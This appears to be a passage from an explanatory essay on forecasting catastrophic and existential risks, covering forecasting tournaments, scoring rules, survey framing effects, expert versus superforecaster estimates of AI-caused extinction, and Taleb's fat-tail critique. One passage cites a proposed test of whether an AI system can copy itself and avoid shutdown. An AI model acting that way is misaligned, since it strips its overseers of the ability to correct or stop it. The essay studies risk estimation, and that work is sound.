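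Moving the group's answer beyond the average makes sense if each person knows something that the others don't. If one has seen troop movements, another has read about unpaid wages and a third knows that the president is abroad, the three facts together justify more confidence than any one alone. Moving the answer makes the group overconfident if all three have read the same newspaper article, so the researchers estimated the power from results. They also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The combined forecasts beat the simple average of an untrained group by as much as 60%, but that figure includes gains from training, teams and selection.

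For an organisation that assesses risks, these findings support scoring forecasts, forming teams and combining estimates, with a short lesson as a quick addition. The priorities differ for an individual, who cannot improve by selecting better forecasters but can still take the lesson, write down probabilities and revise them when new information arrives.

### What most dangers lack

The tournament had features that make good judgement easier to learn and measure, and that are missing when a homeowner judges the risk of a flood. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and their wording specified in advance what would count as a yes. Forecasters could see their scores and skip questions they knew nothing about.

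Forecasting skill weakens over longer horizons. Paal reports that the experts in Tetlock's earlier study did little better than guessing when they looked more than five years ahead. The Norwegian questions had an average horizon of 521 days, much longer than the Good Judgment Project's but far shorter than that of an engineer who has to judge whether a dam will last 50 years. Researchers have since asked superforecasters about the risk of human extinction, for which there is no record to score.

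Most tournament questions also asked whether something would happen, and seldom how much harm it would do. A person can be well calibrated about whether an epidemic will reach their country and still badly misjudge how many people it will kill. The forecasters also had little at stake beyond a place on a leader board, whereas someone judging a lump in their own body may be too frightened to start from a base rate.

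Rare dangers cause the most difficulty, because mistakes about them barely change the Brier score. Suppose a type of accident has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year, and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is ten times too high, but it worsens the expected score by only 0.009², or about 0.00008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain from training in the project's best season was about 300 times as large. Finding out whether 0.1% or 1% is right would take roughly 500 such questions, which would produce one accident or none if the chance were 0.1% and about five if it were 1%. The whole four-year tournament had about 500 questions, and most concerned much more likely events.

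## Estimates of catastrophes that have never happened

A few estimates of the chance of human extinction are based on historical records. In 2022 the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of asteroid impacts on the moon to put the chance of an extinction-sized impact on Earth in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Nobody can do the same for a nuclear war that kills everyone, an engineered virus or an AI system that turns against people, because none of these has happened. Forecasters get no feedback on such dangers, so the task fails Bolger and Wright's test of learnability almost completely. Researchers can't check whether the estimates are right, but they can check whether question wording or argument changes them, and whether the people who make them are accurate about nearer events.

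### Which way the known biases might push

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the laboratory findings to dangers that threaten all of humanity. He is an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, so he was not neutral. Most of the errors he describes would make people worry too little.

People judge a danger by the cases they can remember, and nobody remembers a human extinction. Yudkowsky thinks people also treat the worst event they have lived through as the worst that can happen, as residents of a flood plain do when they prepare only for a flood as large as the last one. Humanity may have come closest to extinction when the Toba volcano erupted about 75,000 years ago, perhaps leaving only a few thousand people alive, but this was long before writing existed.

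People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Extinction could come from any of several causes, including some nobody has thought of. The same weakness makes detailed reassurance too persuasive. Suppose an official says a technology is safe because five safeguards will all work. If each independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five will work is only 59%.

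Feelings about a technology may mislead people too. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. After years of more detailed work, he still expected the benefits, but AI had become one of his main worries. Scope neglect affects how much people care about a war that kills 100 million people instead of 10 million, rather than how likely they think it is.

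Other errors the chapter describes would make people worry too much. The conjunction error can make a vivid story about how the world ends seem more probable than the bare statement that it ends. Films such as *The Terminator* may anchor people's estimates.

Overconfidence can distort estimates in either direction. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and later called this "complete gibberish". He also writes that when experts put the odds against a danger at a million to one without hard data or a well-tested model, the real odds are probably more like twenty to one. Part of his evidence is a follow-up to the 1978 death survey. People who gave odds of at least a million to one that they had picked the more common of two causes of death were right only 90% of the time. But those were quiz questions with two possible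 answers. Applying the same conversion to far-fetched dangers would give a risk of about 5% to any that an expert had casually dismissed.

It is unclear whether these effects together make people overestimate or underestimate such risks. The 1978 survey is evidence against Yudkowsky's conclusion, since people overestimated rare causes of death. Hedging would also lead someone who thinks a chance is tiny to name a larger one. He thinks extinction is different because it has no past cases, which is plausible but untested, and testing it would require knowing the true probability. He acknowledged that there were not yet any experiments on the psychology of existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers have since used questions about these risks to test two of his other claims, that irrelevant numbers distort answers and that people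 cling to their views when they hear opposing arguments.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*).

The tournament had four stages. People first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth they read the arguments of another mixed team and could revise their forecasts again.

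The organisers wanted to pay people for good forecasts, which is difficult when the question is about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each team predicts the median forecast of another team of good forecasters, and the organisers can score that prediction within days. Since the other team is also trying to find the truth, each team's best strategy should be to work out the answer honestly. However, two teams with the same mistaken belief will both score well. The paper acknowledges this and recommends trusting the method only as far as it agrees with ordinary measures of accuracy. In the tournament, participants could earn bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts well and for writing persuasive explanations.

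These median estimates for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it. A catastrophe here is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity. In the last two rows, the experts are specialists in the subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
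| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The organisers say that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the specialists' figure for extinction is between seven and eight times the superforecasters' in both cases, so the disagreements about extinction are almost the same size as ratios.

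Estimates also vary enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. The three subjects require largely different technical knowledge, so a general outlook probably influences the answers. Or some people may just use larger numbers than others, as in the study where people marked the danger of everyday activities on a line.

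The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% against 19%. Specialists who consider extinction too far-fetched to take seriously are unlikely to spend four months discussing it, so the experts' medians may be higher than those of their fields. The superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on questions that mostly closed within a few months.

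### Why debate changed so little

Neither group moved the other's estimates much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence by Bayes' rule, because someone who learns that an equally well-informed person estimates a risk as six times higher should usually treat that as evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as an explanation, and say it may be stronger when nobody will be able to prove a forecaster wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

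The tournament's format could also explain the lack of movement. Participants who commented on the announcement describe written discussions between mostly anonymous users, with replies that often took more than a week. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. In *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the results, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI before and had too little time to absorb them.

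In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these explanations in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 experts who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Afterwards each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

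The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the second change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Lack of time or understanding therefore can't be the main reason for the disagreement, at least for these 22 people. They may have been unusually stubborn, since the researchers chose them for their opposing views.

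The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the groups by only 1.2 points. They give an example of how little a useful question might move a sceptic. Someone starts at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a "yes". After a "yes" the estimate rises to 3.37%, and after a "no" it falls to 0.41%. The three estimates are consistent, because 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is about 1, but all of them are far below the worried group's.

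Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of base rate. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached new continents. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which base rate is right, just as it doesn't determine whether a surgeon should quote the death rate for all patients or for healthy ones.

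The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy in that time, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median worried participant 40%. They disagreed mostly about how soon AI would cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Several sceptics also said that a 1% risk of this kind was alarmingly high, so two people whose estimates differ by 20 percentage points can want the same policy.

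### Percentages and "1 in X"

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities before they answered. These ranged from tails on a coin flip (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians were:

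| Event by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

Asking for the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage cut the public's median estimate by a factor of 750,000. The median was close to the experts' 6% when people answered in percentages, but in the "1 in X" format the public appeared to think extinction almost impossible.

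Anchoring is one explanation. The median of 1 in 15 million is slightly less likely than the rarest example on the list, a particular baby growing up to be president, and people may have assumed that extinction must be at least as unlikely as that. The percentage format may also anchor answers, because people rarely see percentages below 1% and may treat 1% as the bottom of the scale.

The other explanation is that most people have no feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. They may only think that extinction is very unlikely, and write down whatever number seems to express that. Earlier surveys support this. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that the lowest option in Randle and Eckersley's 2015 survey was 1%, described as "No chance, almost no chance". When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100,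 the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%. Some people who answered 1% probably meant "practically zero".

The two explanations work together, since an anchor has the most influence on someone who has no number in mind. The survey can't separate their contributions because it changed the format and added the examples at the same time. A reader of the announcement proposed a better test. Some people would see the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and others would answer in "1 in X" after seeing only everyday examples, such as a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

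The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, at 40% in the first format and 50% in the second. The reference figures in the 1978 survey likewise changed people's estimates but hardly changed their ranking of the causes. Public surveys about extinction may therefore show policymakers something about which dangers people consider larger, but almost nothing about how large people think those dangers are.

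An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is reasonable, but the tournament didn't test it. Even a far weaker effect would matter. If the other format had lowered the superforecasters' estimates tenfold, their 1% estimate for extinction would have been 1 in 1,000. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had recommended that forecasters first practise on probabilities below 1%, which ordinary tournaments seldom require.

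### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

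Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This limits what such a check can reveal about catastrophes, since a rule that predicts no disaster will look accurate every year until one happens.

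Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

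The 2.3% alone doesn't show bad calibration. But the superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of only 9.7%, which looks more like a shared mistake about the speed of AI progress than bad luck, though four results from the same technology are not four independent tests.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. So neither group always expected too little change, and teaching them to expect faster progress would have made these forecasts worse.

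The Institute found that accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The superforecasters' record is therefore a weaker reason to prefer their 1% estimate of extinction risk than it first appears. The experts' better forecasts about AI don't show that their 6% is right either, since a person can foresee that AI will solve mathematics problems and be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, which will allow a longer test.

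### Estimates that depend on the speed of AI progress

A more recent survey separated the danger of AI from the speed of its development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public said between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They did so for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert estimates were:

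| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An overall estimate should therefore depend on how likely each future is. Ignoring intermediate cases, an expert who accepts the last row and gives rapid progress a 30% chance should estimate 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4%. With an 80% chance of rapid progress, the estimate rises to 8.4%. Experts will know by 2030 whether progress was rapid, so they can check and correct that part of the estimate as they would an ordinary forecast, but nobody will know by then whether the 2% and the 10% are right.

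The experts also estimated the risk of much smaller harms, and these estimates were higher than the public's. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Forecasts of these smaller events are easier to check than forecasts of a global catastrophe, although 2050 is still a long way off.

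### Whether yes-or-no forecasts can measure extreme risks

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for extreme dangers, however good the forecasters are. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) distinguishes the chance that a loss exceeds some threshold from the expected size of the loss. Tournaments score people on their estimates of the chance, but an insurer or a health ministry also needs to know the size.

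Suppose that three kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance a year of killing more than a million people, and that for tolls above a million the chance is

P(more than x deaths) = 1% × (1 million / x)^α

α sets how quickly disasters become rarer as their death toll rises. A disaster with twice the toll is 25% as likely if α = 2, 50% as likely if α = 1, and about 71% as likely if α = 0.5. The averages below assume that no disaster can kill more than about 8 billion people.

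| α | Average toll when it exceeds a million | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 20,000 |
| 1 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 178 million | 1.8 million |

A forecaster who correctly gives three dangers a 1% chance each can still miss a 90-fold difference in how dangerous they are. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when its tail exponent, α, is small. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) reports that α is below 1 for past pandemics. Most of the expected deaths then come from the few largest outbreaks, and the average of past outbreaks is a poor guide to the next. The paper recommends extreme value theory, a set of methods for estimating how bad the worst cases can be from the largest on record, which Dutch engineers use to set the height of dykes. For contagious dangers, it also calls for evidence that something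 is harmless before society accepts it. It describes the use of forecasting tournaments for such risks as a "masquerade".

Taleb makes the same argument against the surveys of causes of death. People asked about floods or tornadoes may allow for an enormous disaster that a few years of statistics would not include, so psychologists may be wrong to call their estimates too high. This is a fair defence of the answers about floods, but it doesn't explain why the same people underestimated deaths from heart disease by a factor of about 30.

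Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that they never meant the tournaments to measure extremes. The organisers chose questions that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a "yes", because those questions can separate good forecasters from bad ones. They see the tournaments and Taleb's work on extreme risks as complementary. A more skilled forecaster can catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. On curves they drew from the tournament results, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. How many false alarms to tolerate is a value judgement for policymakers, and Taleb may reasonably want to tolerate many.

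The best argument from defenders of such estimates is that precaution also requires judging probabilities. Anyone can invent a story in which a genetically modified crop or a particle accelerator destroys the world. Unless society bans everything, someone has to decide which stories are too improbable to act on, even if nobody states a number. Taleb and his co-authors make the same kind of judgement when they call some claims of risk frivolous.

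Tetlock and his co-authors also concede that the benefit of training and selecting forecasters probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the benefit disappears. They suggest scoring rules that penalise people more for dismissing a rare event that then occurs. If one forecaster gave such an event 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, would give 4.6 and 9.2, but this larger penalty applies only if the event occurs.

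In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) question whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would affect any practical decision. It might not, but Tetlock and his co-authors had asked what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. An improvement of that size in the forecast would surely have justified some preparation.

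Taleb's point about size is correct, and it applies to the tournament's estimates of catastrophe. The experts' 20% covers both a disaster that kills 800 million people and one that kills 4 billion. His point applies much less to the estimates of extinction, because extinction kills everyone and so either happens or doesn't. But nobody can show that a forecaster is good at predicting extinction. Extreme value theory doesn't solve this, because there is no record of AI disasters to extrapolate from. Even for pandemics, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo warn that growing global travel makes past outbreaks an inadequate guide to the present risk.

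Ezra Karger, who led the work on the tournament, makes a more modest case for it in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says forecasting is only one approach to such problems, but people who hold hearings and workshops on AI or disease already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A written estimate may be off by a factor of a thousand, as the survey of graduates suggests, but other people can at least ask where it came from.
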